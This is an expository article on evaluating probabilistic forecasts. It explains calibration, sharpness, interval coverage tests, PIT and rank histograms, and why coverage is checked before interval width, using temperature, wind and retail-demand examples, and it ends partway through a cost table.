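# Calibration and Sharpness in Probabilistic Forecasts: Why Interval Coverage Is Checked First

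## What do calibration and sharpness mean?

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is. "The high tomorrow will be 73°F" is a point forecast, which gives a single number without indicating how far off it might be. "There is a 90% chance that tomorrow's high will be between 68 and 78°F" also expresses the uncertainty. Weather services, central banks, epidemiologists and financial risk managers issue probabilistic forecasts.

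A point forecast can be judged by subtracting it from the outcome, since both are numbers. Probabilistic forecasts are harder to judge because each one is a whole distribution, while the outcome is still a single number. Statisticians therefore look at two qualities, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. For example, over many days with a 90% interval, about nine in ten daily high temperatures should fall inside. Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are.

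### The predictive distribution and its intervals

Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about tomorrow's high temperature follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 73°F and a standard deviation of 3°F. This is the forecaster's predictive distribution, F. Its cumulative function, written F(x), is the probability the forecaster gives to a high at or below x, so F(73) is 0.50 and F(78) is about 0.95.

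The inverse of F gives the quantiles. The quantile at probability τ is the smallest temperature x at which F(x) reaches τ. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, write it as F⁻¹(τ) = inf{x : τ ≤ F(x)}. The median is the 50% quantile. In the example, the 5% quantile is 68.1°F and the 95% quantile is 77.9°F.

A central prediction interval runs between two quantiles, with equal probability below the lower one and above the upper one. The 90% interval uses the 5% and 95% quantiles, which gives 68 to 78°F after rounding. The 50% interval uses the 25% and 75% quantiles, which gives 71 to 75°F. A central interval at level 1 − α runs from F⁻¹(α/2) to F⁻¹(1 − α/2). Because "central" refers to probability rather than distance, the interval reaches further from the median on one side than on the other when the distribution is lopsided, as it usually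 is for rainfall.

In an interval forecast, the probability matters as much as the endpoints. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, pointed out that a temperature range given without a probability, such as 70 to 76°F, can mean near certainty in settled weather and only an even chance in changeable weather, and the public cannot tell which. They ran an experiment in which US National Weather Service forecasters in Denver gave intervals with probabilities.

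Two of the four Denver forecasters built their intervals by repeated halving. They first named the median, the temperature that the high was equally likely to be above or below. Then they split the range below it into two equally likely parts, which gave the 25% quantile, and split the bottom part again to get the 12.5% quantile. They did the same above the median. These five even-odds judgments gave them a 50% and a 75% central interval.

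Murphy and Winkler thought complete distributions were impractical because they would take a forecaster too long to assess and be too hard to explain to the public. Computers have since removed much of the labour, and a predictive distribution can now be given as a formula, a large random sample from F or a list of quantiles. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the COVID-19 Forecast Hubs, which collected pandemic forecasts from many research groups, used quantiles.

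### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

Murphy and Winkler called their intervals "credible intervals", a name statisticians also use for intervals about unknown parameters. They were prediction intervals, because each was for an outcome that someone would soon observe. A confidence interval, by contrast, is for a fixed quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the long-run average September high in Denver.

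Confidence intervals and prediction intervals can differ greatly in width. Suppose 100 past September highs have a mean of 73°F and a standard deviation of 10°F, and are independent draws from a normal distribution. A 90% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from 71.3 to 74.7°F. A 90% prediction interval for the next September day runs from 56.3 to 89.7°F, about ten times as wide. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval would settle at a width of about 33°F because individual days would still vary around the average. If the confidence interval were used to forecast each day's high, most highs would fall outside it.

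Prediction intervals are also easier to check than confidence intervals. The next day's thermometer reading shows whether a prediction interval contained the outcome, and a year of daily forecasts provides hundreds of such checks. The true long-run average is unknown, so nobody can count how often confidence intervals contain it except in a simulation.

### Coverage and calibration

The nominal level of an interval is the probability with which the forecaster expects it to contain the outcome, such as 90% for the range from 68 to 78°F. Empirical coverage is the share of past outcomes that fell inside the intervals issued for them. The two Denver forecasters who used repeated halving made 132 forecasts. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) reports that 45.5% of the temperatures fell inside the 50% intervals and 73.5% inside the 75% intervals.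 These percentages correspond to 60 and 97 temperatures, compared with the 66 and 99 expected if coverage had matched the nominal levels exactly.

Chance can easily produce shortfalls of that size. Undercoverage means that empirical coverage is below the nominal level by more than chance explains. Bosse and colleagues call forecasts that undercover overconfident, and forecasts that cover more than their nominal level conservative.

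Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes across the whole distribution, so it is broader than the coverage of one interval. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen call a forecast calibrated if nobody could distinguish the outcome from a random draw from the predictive distribution. Forecasts can fail this test even when their coverage is about right. When Murphy and Winkler repeated their experiment in Milwaukee, the 50% intervals contained 53.9% of the temperatures, close to the nominal level. But 28.0% of the temperatures lay above the intervals and only 18.1% below, when each side should have had 25%. The forecasts tended to be slightly too cold, which could not be seen from the coverage figure alone.

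Calibration has several forms, some stricter than others. Probabilistic calibration requires central intervals of every level to have the right coverage on average over all forecasts. Statisticians check it with probability integral transform (PIT) values, F(x), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and x is the outcome. Autocalibration is stricter and requires that, among cases that received the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

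All these versions of calibration must be checked against outcomes. No one can tell whether an interval is calibrated when it is issued, and a single temperature outside a 90% interval proves little, since one outcome in ten should fall outside. Calibration is also a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so it can change when the forecasts do not. If someone compared the Denver forecasts with temperatures recorded in Milwaukee, the interval widths would stay the same, but the calibration would presumably be very poor.

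### Sharpness

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcome is known. The usual measure is the average width of the central prediction intervals at a chosen level. When widths vary considerably between occasions, the average doesn't show this variation, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend box plots of the widths, which they call a sharpness diagram.

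Sharpness has a slightly different definition for yes-or-no events such as rain. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, defines it as the tendency to predict extreme values, meaning probabilities near 0 or 1. The idea is the same, since such a probability concentrates the forecast on one of the two outcomes.

An interval's width means little without a comparison. Six degrees would be wide for a sea temperature in the tropics and narrow for a spring day in Colorado. The usual comparison is the climatological forecast, which always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes. Murphy and Winkler built a version of it for each month from the five preceding years of Denver temperatures, and reported its calibration and sharpness alongside those of the forecasters' intervals.

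| Denver, 132 forecasts | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 75% intervals | Average width, 50% | Average width, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 45.5% | 73.5% | 6.2°F | 11.7°F |
| Climatology | 44.7% | 65.2% | 14.8°F | 24.2°F |

The forecasters' intervals were less than half as wide as the climatological ones. The extra width did not make the climatological intervals better calibrated, and the 75% intervals contained noticeably fewer than 75% of the observed temperatures. A wide interval can still miss the observed temperature if it is placed too high or too low. Murphy and Winkler suspected that unusual temperatures during the experiment partly caused such errors.

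### How the rule took shape

Murphy and Winkler called agreement between probabilities and frequencies "reliability", as meteorologists still do. Their *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992) includes "calibration (or reliability)" in its list of qualities. In the 1970s, their counterpart to sharpness was "precision". They defined it loosely as the closeness of individual forecasts to individual outcomes, but for their variable-width intervals they measured it by width alone.

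Murphy and Winkler also saw that calibration and sharpness had to be judged together. The other forecasters in Denver were given fixed interval widths and chose the probabilities instead. They gave intervals 5°F wide an average probability of 60%, but only 46% of the temperatures fell inside. Their forecasts looked far more precise than climatology, under which intervals of the same width had an average probability of 23%. Murphy and Winkler warned that this precision might be "at least partially spurious" because the forecasts were unreliable.

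In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, the statistician Philip Dawid (1984) held that one should assess a forecaster only on the pairs of forecasts issued and outcomes observed. How the forecaster arrived at the forecasts is irrelevant, and so is anything the forecaster would have predicted had events gone differently. The same assessment therefore applies to a meteorologist's hunch, a physical simulation and a table of past temperatures. Dawid called this approach "prequential", a word he explains in *Prequential Analysis* as a combination of "predictive" and "sequential". The principle suits forecasting well because we can record forecasts and temperatures, but not the true probabilities behind tomorrow's weather.

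Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, then gave the pairs a mathematical form. They started from the joint distribution of forecasts f and outcomes x, that is, how often each combination occurs, and split it into factors. One of their two ways of splitting it is

p(f, x) = p(x | f) · p(f).

The factor p(x | f) describes what happened when the forecast was f, and the forecasts are calibrated if those outcomes match them. The factor p(f) describes how often the forecaster issued each forecast and involves no outcomes. They called this the calibration-refinement factorisation. Their framework was built around forecasts that consist of a single number, such as a temperature or a chance of rain, and a full predictive distribution is harder to work with.

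In economics, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) studied how to evaluate density forecasts, which are predictive distributions for continuous quantities such as stock returns, in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. They thought that researchers had neglected the question because density forecasts used to require dubious assumptions, few users had asked for them, and evaluating them looked difficult. Computing power had since removed much of the need for those assumptions, and the growth of financial risk management had created demand.

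Someone who relies on a forecast chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under it. Different users have different losses, so no ranking of two wrong forecasts can satisfy everybody. Suppose the true distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecast A has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and forecast B has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user who needs only the mean prefers A. Another user needs the average of the squared outcome, whose true value is 1. It is 4 under forecast A and 2 under forecast B, so this user prefers B.

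Whatever their loss function, though, all users do at least as well with the correct distribution as with any other. Diebold and colleagues therefore proposed using the PIT values to test whether the forecasts are correct. They noted that if a sequence of distributions is correct, so are its intervals at every level, so testing the whole distribution replaces testing the intervals at each level separately.

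Gneiting and colleagues set out to fill this gap in 2007. In their framework, the outcome on each occasion t is a random draw from a true distribution G_t, and the ideal forecaster issues F_t = G_t every time. Nobody observes G_t, so nobody can check this equality directly. The standard substitute was to check PIT values, but these checks were too weak. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill had already described a forecaster who passes them almost perfectly even though every forecast is biased. Gneiting and colleagues showed that other forecasters who are clearly not ideal can pass as well.

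They proposed looking for forecasts by "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". "Subject to" makes calibration a condition, so narrower distributions cannot make up for poor calibration, as they could if the two qualities were scored separately and added together. One first checks which forecasters are calibrated, then prefers the one among them with the most concentrated distributions.

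The rule has two parts because either quality is easy to achieve alone. Neither of the following forecasters needs current weather information. One who issues the climatological distribution every day can be calibrated, as long as the climate holds steady. One who gives a single temperature a probability of 100% every day is maximally sharp. The rule therefore checks calibration against the outcomes first, then uses sharpness to compare the forecasters who are calibrated.

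Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen connect the rule to three properties of forecasts that Murphy distinguished in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone decide. In their reading, calibration corresponds to quality and sharpness to value.

The rule puts calibration first, but Gneiting and colleagues were mostly worried about sharpness. Comparative studies at the time tended to report the accuracy of point forecasts and the uniformity of PIT values, but not the width of the distributions. Gneiting and colleagues reduced their paper to a single recommendation, that people who rank forecasters should routinely assess sharpness.

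## How is the coverage of a nominal interval checked?

The simplest check of calibration is to count how many outcomes fell inside their intervals and compare the count with the number expected. If a forecaster gives a 90% interval for the high temperature on each of 200 days, about 180 of the highs should fall inside. The count will rarely be exactly 180, so the check also needs an estimate of how much it could differ from 180 by chance alone.

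### Counting hits

Whoever checks coverage should choose the nominal level and the number of forecasts beforehand. Trying several levels and reporting only the best result makes the forecasts seem better calibrated than they are. They can seem worse than they are if someone repeats the test every week and stops at the first significant shortfall, because a shortfall is more likely to occur by chance over many tests than in one. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests for monitoring forecasts as outcomes arrive.

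The forecasts must also be out of sample, meaning that neither the forecaster nor the model had access to the outcomes beforehand. A model usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so its intervals can cover the old outcomes well but the new ones badly. Diebold and colleagues, for example, fitted their models to 4,133 daily US share returns from 1962 to 1978, then checked the forecasts on 4,298 returns from 1979 to 1995.

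An outcome inside its interval is a hit and any other outcome is a miss, so empirical coverage is the number of hits divided by the number of forecasts, n. If each interval has probability p of containing its outcome, and the hits are independent of one another, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The standard error of the coverage is then

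√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose that 164 of the 200 temperatures fell inside their 90% intervals. Coverage is then 82%, which is 8 percentage points too low. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points, so the shortfall is 3.8 standard errors. A calibrated forecaster would have coverage this low or lower about four times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

Now suppose there were only 20 forecasts and 16 hits. Coverage is 80%, which is lower than 82%, but the exact binomial distribution shows that a calibrated forecaster would get 16 hits or fewer about 13% of the time. The normal approximation gives about 7%, which is too low, and is best avoided with so few forecasts. The result doesn't show that the forecaster is calibrated either. A forecaster whose intervals had a true coverage of 80% would get 16 hits or fewer 59% of the time, so 20 forecasts are too few to distinguish between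 the two.

How many forecasts would settle it depends on the size of the shortfall. Suppose the true coverage is p₁ and the nominal level is p₀. A common standard is a two-sided test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time and detects the real shortfall 80% of the time. The number of independent forecasts required is

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

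Telling 85% coverage from 90% takes about 316 forecasts, which a forecaster who issues one a month would need 26 years to collect. Telling 80% from 90% takes only 86, but 88% from 90% takes more than 1,800. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives sample sizes of this kind from the normal approximation.

With very large samples, even small shortfalls in coverage become statistically significant. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from each method.

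| Wind forecasting method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (latest wind speed, with a spread from recent errors) | 50.9% | 89.2% |
| Autoregressive (statistical model of past wind speeds) | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Regime-switching space–time model | 51.2% | 88.4% |

If the forecasts were independent, the standard error at the 90% level would be 0.4 points. The space–time model's coverage of 88.4% would then be 3.8 standard errors too low, the same as 82% coverage in 200 forecasts. But few users would notice a shortfall of 1.6 points, while a shortfall of 8 points nearly doubles the number of misses. The shortfall is therefore worth reporting in percentage points as well as in standard errors.

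### Misses above and below

A central 90% interval should have 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above it. In the example with 200 forecasts and 36 misses, a split of 18 below and 18 above would suggest that the intervals were too narrow, and widening them would be sensible. A split of 2 below and 34 above would suggest that they were too low and mainly needed to be moved up.

In Murphy and Winkler's Milwaukee experiment, coverage was close to the nominal level even though the misses were uneven. The binomial distribution gives the probability of such a split arising by chance, because each of a calibrated forecaster's misses is equally likely to fall on either side of the interval. If 20 of the 200 temperatures missed their intervals, coverage would be exactly 90%, but a split of 15 on one side and 5 on the other, or a more uneven one, would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

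Misses above and below the interval can also have very different consequences. Suppose an engineer sets the height of a flood wall at the top of a 90% interval for the river level. A river level below the interval causes no flooding. But if 10% of floods exceed the top of the interval instead of 5%, the wall fails twice as often as planned, even when overall coverage is 90%.

These counts do not show when the misses happened or which forecasts they came from. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most researchers tested only overall coverage, which can be right even if the misses cluster or one group of cases has far too many.

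### Checking every level at once

Correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee correct coverage at another, so checking only one level can miss errors. The autoregressive wind forecasts had almost perfect coverage at the 90% level, but their 50% intervals contained 55.6% of the wind speeds. If the 5,136 forecasts were independent, that excess would be eight standard errors.

PIT values can be used to check all levels together. Under the normal forecast with a mean of 73°F and a standard deviation of 3°F, a high of 73°F has a PIT value of 0.50 and a high of 78°F has a PIT value of about 0.95. An outcome falls inside the central 90% interval when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, and inside the 50% interval when it is between 0.25 and 0.75.

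For an ideal forecaster, PIT values are uniform, meaning that they are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reason is that a PIT value is at most p exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's p quantile. If the outcome really is a draw from F, this happens with probability p:

P(F(x) ≤ p) = P(x ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p.

If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of PIT values should fall below 0.1, another 10% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This holds whatever the shape of each day's distribution, so the evaluator can combine wide forecasts for changeable days with narrow forecasts for settled ones.

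The probability integral transform (PIT) requires a continuous distribution. If a forecast gives a 60% probability to no rain at all, every dry day has a PIT value of 0.6, which produces a spike. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a randomised version that removes the spike. In this example, it replaces the value on each dry day with a random number between 0 and 0.6.

### Reading a PIT histogram

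Forecasters usually check the PIT values for uniformity by plotting a histogram, which should be roughly flat. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, the share of PIT values in the middle 18 is the coverage of the 90% intervals, and the share in the middle 10 is the coverage of the 50% intervals. The first and last bins show how often outcomes fell below and above the 90% intervals.

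Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 100,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and drew PIT histograms for four wrong forecasts. The table gives each histogram's shape and the theoretical miss rate of the forecast's 90% interval.

| Forecast | Shape of the histogram | Outcomes below the interval | Outcomes above the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high (mean 0.5) | Slopes down to the right | 12.6% | 1.6% | 85.8% |
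| Too narrow (standard deviation 0.75) | U-shaped | 10.9% | 10.9% | 78.3% |
| Too wide (standard deviation 2) | Hump-shaped | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Skewed, with a long right tail | Tall at the left end, almost empty at the right | 19.9% | Under 0.1% | 80.1% |

When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails, which gives PIT values near 0 or 1 and raises both ends of the histogram. When forecasts are too wide, most PIT values gather in the middle. If forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to land in the lower part of the distribution, so the bars on the left are taller. If forecasts are too low, the histogram slopes upwards to the right.

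Real histograms can combine these shapes. Diebold and colleagues found a "butterfly" when they used a fixed normal distribution to forecast daily share returns. The histogram had a bump in the middle and a wing at each end because the market had more quiet days and more extreme days than the distribution predicted.

Chance also makes the bars uneven. Diebold and colleagues drew binomial error bands around the expected height of each bar. With 200 independent forecasts and 10 bins, the expected count is 20 PIT values per bin, and about 95% of counts will be between 12 and 28. About one bar in twenty will fall outside its band even if the forecaster is ideal, so a smooth slope or a pair of raised ends is much stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single stray bar. Narrower bins increase the chance variation relative to the height of the bars, and the review *Forecasting* (2020) advises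 choosing the number of bins with care when there are few forecasts.

A U shape can come from forecasts that are too narrow, or from forecasts that are too high in winter and too low in summer. A flat histogram can also come from poor forecasts, as in the example of Hamill's biased forecaster. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, describe uniformity as an aggregate property that doesn't establish whether individual forecasts are conditionally calibrated.

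Formal tests of uniformity can supplement the histogram. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses several. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of PIT values below p and p itself. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1, so it is more sensitive to errors in the tails. Pearson's test compares the count in each bin with the expected count. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends tests like Kolmogorov–Smirnov because they don't depend on a choice of bins. Diebold and colleagues thought these tests were of little use alone, because a rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts.

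### Rank histograms for ensembles

Weather services often run a forecasting model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting forecasts, called an ensemble, serve as a sample from the predictive distribution. For ensembles, the equivalent of a PIT histogram is a rank histogram. To make one, the evaluator ranks the observed value among the values in each ensemble, from lowest to highest, and counts how often each rank occurs.

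An ensemble of nine temperatures leaves ten places for the observation: below all nine, in one of the eight gaps between neighbours, or above all nine. If the ensemble is calibrated, each place is equally likely. The observation will therefore fall outside the ensemble 20% of the time, so the range from the lowest to the highest temperature is an 80% interval. With K members, the range is an interval at level (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is 96% for an ensemble of 50.

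Rank histograms have the same shapes and interpretation as PIT histograms, but measurement errors can distort them. Hamill recommended allowing for these errors. A faulty thermometer scatters the recorded temperatures more widely than the real ones, so more of the recorded temperatures fall outside the ensemble. This can produce a U shape even when the ensemble is calibrated for the real temperature.

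Finite samples also complicate the PIT-based checks that the European Central Bank recommends for banks' internal risk models. When a bank calculates PIT values from a limited sample of reference values instead of a known distribution, they are not exactly uniform even if the model is right. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) questions whether standard tests of uniformity apply directly to these values.

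### Coverage plots and the probabilistic calibration error

Many forecasts consist of a list of quantiles, as in the COVID-19 Forecast Hubs. Bosse and colleagues offer two plots for this format. One, the interval coverage plot, compares the nominal level of each central interval with its empirical coverage. If the nominal level is on the horizontal axis, calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal, and forecasts whose intervals contain too few observations lie below it.

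A quantile coverage plot compares each quantile's level with the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. Unlike an interval coverage plot, it shows the direction of the misses. If forecasts are too high, the whole line is above the diagonal. If they are too narrow, the line is above the diagonal for quantiles below the median and below the diagonal for quantiles above it. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, add bands that indicate how far the line could be from the diagonal by chance.

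The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) reduces a quantile coverage plot to one number, the average distance from the diagonal. For M quantile levels τ₁ to τ_M,

PCE = (1/M) Σⱼ |τⱼ − p̂(τⱼ)|,

where p̂(τⱼ) is the share of outcomes at or below the forecasts' τⱼ quantiles. Some researchers square the differences, as *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) does. An error of 0.05 at every level then gives 0.0025 instead of 0.05, so results are comparable only if they use the same version.

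Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the absolute version with nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. They studied time series foundation models, which are pretrained on many time series and can forecast new ones without refitting. PCE ranges from 0 to 0.5, and they considered values below 0.05 much better than values above 0.15, as a loose guide. The models' PCE was generally near or below 0.05 on five of the six datasets.

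A low PCE does not guarantee good interval coverage, though. The forecasts in the earlier table that were too narrow have a PCE of only 0.045, but their 90% intervals contain just 78% of outcomes. One reason is that the average includes levels near the median, where forecasts of the wrong width have little or no error. Another is that an interval's shortfall combines the errors at both of its ends. The forecasts that were too high have a PCE of 0.151, even though their 90% intervals contain more of the outcomes, 86%. Someone who needs reliable intervals should therefore check their coverage directly.

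PCE also ignores the sign of each error, so it does not show whether the intervals cover too much or too little. Adler and colleagues added a signed measure, the centred calibration error, which averages nominal minus empirical coverage over intervals at the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% levels. A positive value means undercoverage. The error is 0.10 for the forecasts that were too narrow and 0.04 for those that were too high, which reverses the order given by PCE.

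Newer results for time series foundation models are less favourable. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations, and their average PCE ranged from about 0.05 to 0.15. Sundial had the highest PCE, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. These figures pool all forecast horizons, so errors at different horizons can cancel out. Calculating PCE at each horizon and then averaging raised it by 40% on average.

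Even calibrated forecasts have a PCE above zero, because chance errors do not cancel once their signs are removed. With nine levels, their expected PCE is about 0.024 for 200 independent forecasts and about 0.075 for 20. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore compared each model's PCE with values simulated for a perfectly calibrated model.

### When forecasts are not independent

The standard errors and sample sizes above assume that each forecast provides separate evidence, but forecasts with overlapping horizons do not. If a forecaster predicts the temperature seven days ahead every day, Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share six days of unknown weather, and a surprise during those days can make both miss. For ideal forecasts k steps ahead, PIT values fewer than k steps apart can be correlated.

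Diebold and colleagues suggested splitting the forecasts into groups that don't overlap. With 200 daily forecasts made seven days ahead, there are seven groups of 28 or 29 forecasts. The first group contains days 1, 8, 15 and so on, and the second contains days 2, 9, 16 and so on. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or less, each group's test must use a threshold of 5%/7, or about 0.7%. The standard error of coverage within a group is nearly 6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 200 independent forecasts.

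Nearby locations cause the same difficulty, since one unexpected cold front can push temperatures outside the intervals at every station in a region. Suppose the 200 forecasts in the first example were for 10 stations on 20 days. If hits at different stations on the same day have a correlation ρ, and there are m stations, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 200 forecasts give about as much information about coverage as 36 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 5.0 points, so the 8-point shortfall is now 1.6 standard errors instead of 3.8. The best estimate of coverage is still 82%, but chance is now a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

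Hamill advised testing a rank histogram for uniformity only with samples far enough apart in time and space to be independent. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests in most applied settings because forecasts are often correlated. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) proposes three tests of uniformity that allow for dependence among PIT values. For a simple coverage count, one can calculate the share of hits on each day and base the standard error on how much those daily shares vary. In the example with 10 stations, this gives 20 daily figures rather than 200 separate hits and misses, though it still assumes that one day's errors are independent of the next day's.

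## Why should coverage be judged before width?

Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, describe as classical the goal of making prediction intervals as narrow as possible while attaining nominal coverage. Coverage should be checked first because the nominal level is a claim about risk that users act on, and because a forecaster can easily produce narrow intervals by understating uncertainty.

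Suppose a forecaster predicts weekly demand for a product, and a planner uses the forecast to decide how much to stock. The median forecast is 10,000 units. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000 units, but the forecaster reports a standard deviation of 600 units.

The forecaster's 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.6 = 0.987 thousand units on each side of the median, from 9,013 to 10,987. The correct interval runs from 8,355 to 11,645, so the forecaster's is 40% narrower. The true coverage of the forecaster's interval is 2Φ(0.987) − 1, or 68%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative function. Their 95% interval covers 76%.

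### The nominal level is a claim about risk

A forecaster who issues a 90% interval claims that the outcome will fall outside it one time in ten. Here demand falls outside the interval 32% of the time, more than three times as often as stated. The forecaster makes no such claim about width, so a width of 1,974 units can't be false by itself, though it may make the interval useful or useless.

The range from 9,013 to 10,987 is a valid 68% interval, so the forecaster could correct the overconfidence by changing only the label. But the relabelled interval would be exactly as wide as the correct 68% interval, so the apparent sharpness would disappear too.

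The argument has less force for people who ignore the level. A buyer who needs only the median gets 10,000 units from either forecast.

### Anyone can narrow an interval

The forecaster could have started with correct intervals and multiplied every width by 0.6, which takes no knowledge of demand. Even a small drop in coverage makes an interval noticeably narrower. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) calculate in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that a normal 95% interval becomes about 4% shorter if its coverage drops by one percentage point.

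*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) points out that widening the intervals trivially raises coverage, so coverage is easy to manipulate too. But a forecaster who widens 90% intervals too much will end up with 97% or 99% coverage, which is visibly above the target. There is no such target for width, so nobody can tell from the widths alone that the intervals are too narrow.

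At equal coverage, a narrower interval is more impressive because, as Askanazi and colleagues explain, shorter calibrated intervals are presumably based on more valuable information. Suppose a rival forecaster knows about upcoming promotions, so their errors have a standard deviation of only 0.8, which they report correctly. Their 90% intervals are 2,632 units wide and cover 90% of outcomes. If we compared only width, the overconfident forecaster would win with 1,974 units, despite knowing less about demand.

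Bias can also make narrow intervals misleading. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compared four models that predict the results of repeated experiments. In simulations, one model produced the narrowest intervals of a certain type in nearly every scenario but rarely had the best coverage. The study concluded that narrow intervals have little value when the point forecasts are biased.

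### Comparing widths at equal coverage

To compare widths fairly, one can first scale each forecaster's intervals to the same coverage. This requires a held-out set of past forecasts and outcomes, and a separate test set for the final comparison.

For each held-out week, the evaluator divides the distance between the outcome and the median by half the width of the interval. A ratio above 1 means the outcome fell outside the interval. The scaling factor is the ratio that 90% of weeks do not exceed. With n weeks, a standard choice is the kth smallest ratio, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9 rounded up, so 200 weeks give the 181st smallest. The evaluator multiplies the widths of the test intervals by this factor, checks that their coverage is now close to 90%, and compares the average widths.

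The overconfident forecaster's factor would be about 1.67, which would widen the intervals from 1,974 to 3,290 units. The rival's factor would be about 1, leaving the width at 2,632 units. At equal coverage, the rival's intervals are therefore 20% narrower, which reverses the ranking.

The estimated factor has a standard error of about 6% with 200 independent held-out weeks and normal errors, so a width difference of 2 or 3% between two forecasters would be weak evidence of a real difference.

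*Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (2026) uses held-out data to set two methods to the same 90% coverage target, then compares their average interval widths. The first method's intervals were narrower on average on all seven datasets. This counted in its favour because both methods had the same coverage target.

The adjustment must be able to narrow intervals as well as widen them. *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target* (2026), a comparison of interval methods on 18 tasks, calibrated each method separately before scoring it, but the correction could only widen intervals, so intervals that were too wide to begin with stayed too wide. The correction was also designed to cover every observation in a group at once, which made the intervals much wider than ordinary 90% intervals.

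A single factor is enough in the stocking example because the forecaster's distribution has the right shape and only its spread is wrong. If the shape is wrong too, the 50% and 95% intervals may need different factors. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) compares the two approaches for Bayesian intervals. Separate factors can correct each level, but the estimate of a single factor is more stable, especially for very high or very low levels.

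Methods with equal coverage may rank differently on width at different forecast horizons. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents software for interval forecasts, compared several methods on data from New South Wales. All had coverage close to 90% over the whole sample. One had the narrowest intervals at the shortest horizon and the widest at the longest, so the better choice depends on how far ahead the user needs to forecast.

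The choice of nominal level can also affect the ranking. Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, observed that studies calibrate their intervals to particular levels, which makes their results hard to compare. They proposed curves that show how width and the miss rate change as the intervals are scaled.

### Users act on the stated level

Suppose each unit left over at the end of the week costs the planner $1, and each unit short costs $19. The stock level that minimises expected cost is a quantile of demand, and *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a report on a winning entry in a retail forecasting competition, gives the standard rule for its level:

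q* = c_s / (c_s + c_h),

where c_s is the cost of a unit short and c_h the cost of a unit left over. In this case q* is 19/20, so the planner should stock to the 95th percentile.

The correct 95th percentile is 11,645 units, but the forecaster puts it at 10,987. A planner who trusts the forecast runs short 16% of the time instead of 5%.

If the planner stocks Q thousand units above the median, the expected shortage in thousands of units is

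L(Q) = φ(Q) − Q(1 − Φ(Q)),

where φ is the standard normal density. The expected number left over is Q + L(Q), so the expected weekly cost in thousands of dollars is Q + 20L(Q).

| | Correct forecast | Overconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 11,645 | 10,987 |
| Expected units left over | 1,666 | 1,072 |
| Expected units short | 21 | 85 |
| Cost of leftovers | $1,666 | $1,072 |
| Cost of shortages | $397 | $1,623 |
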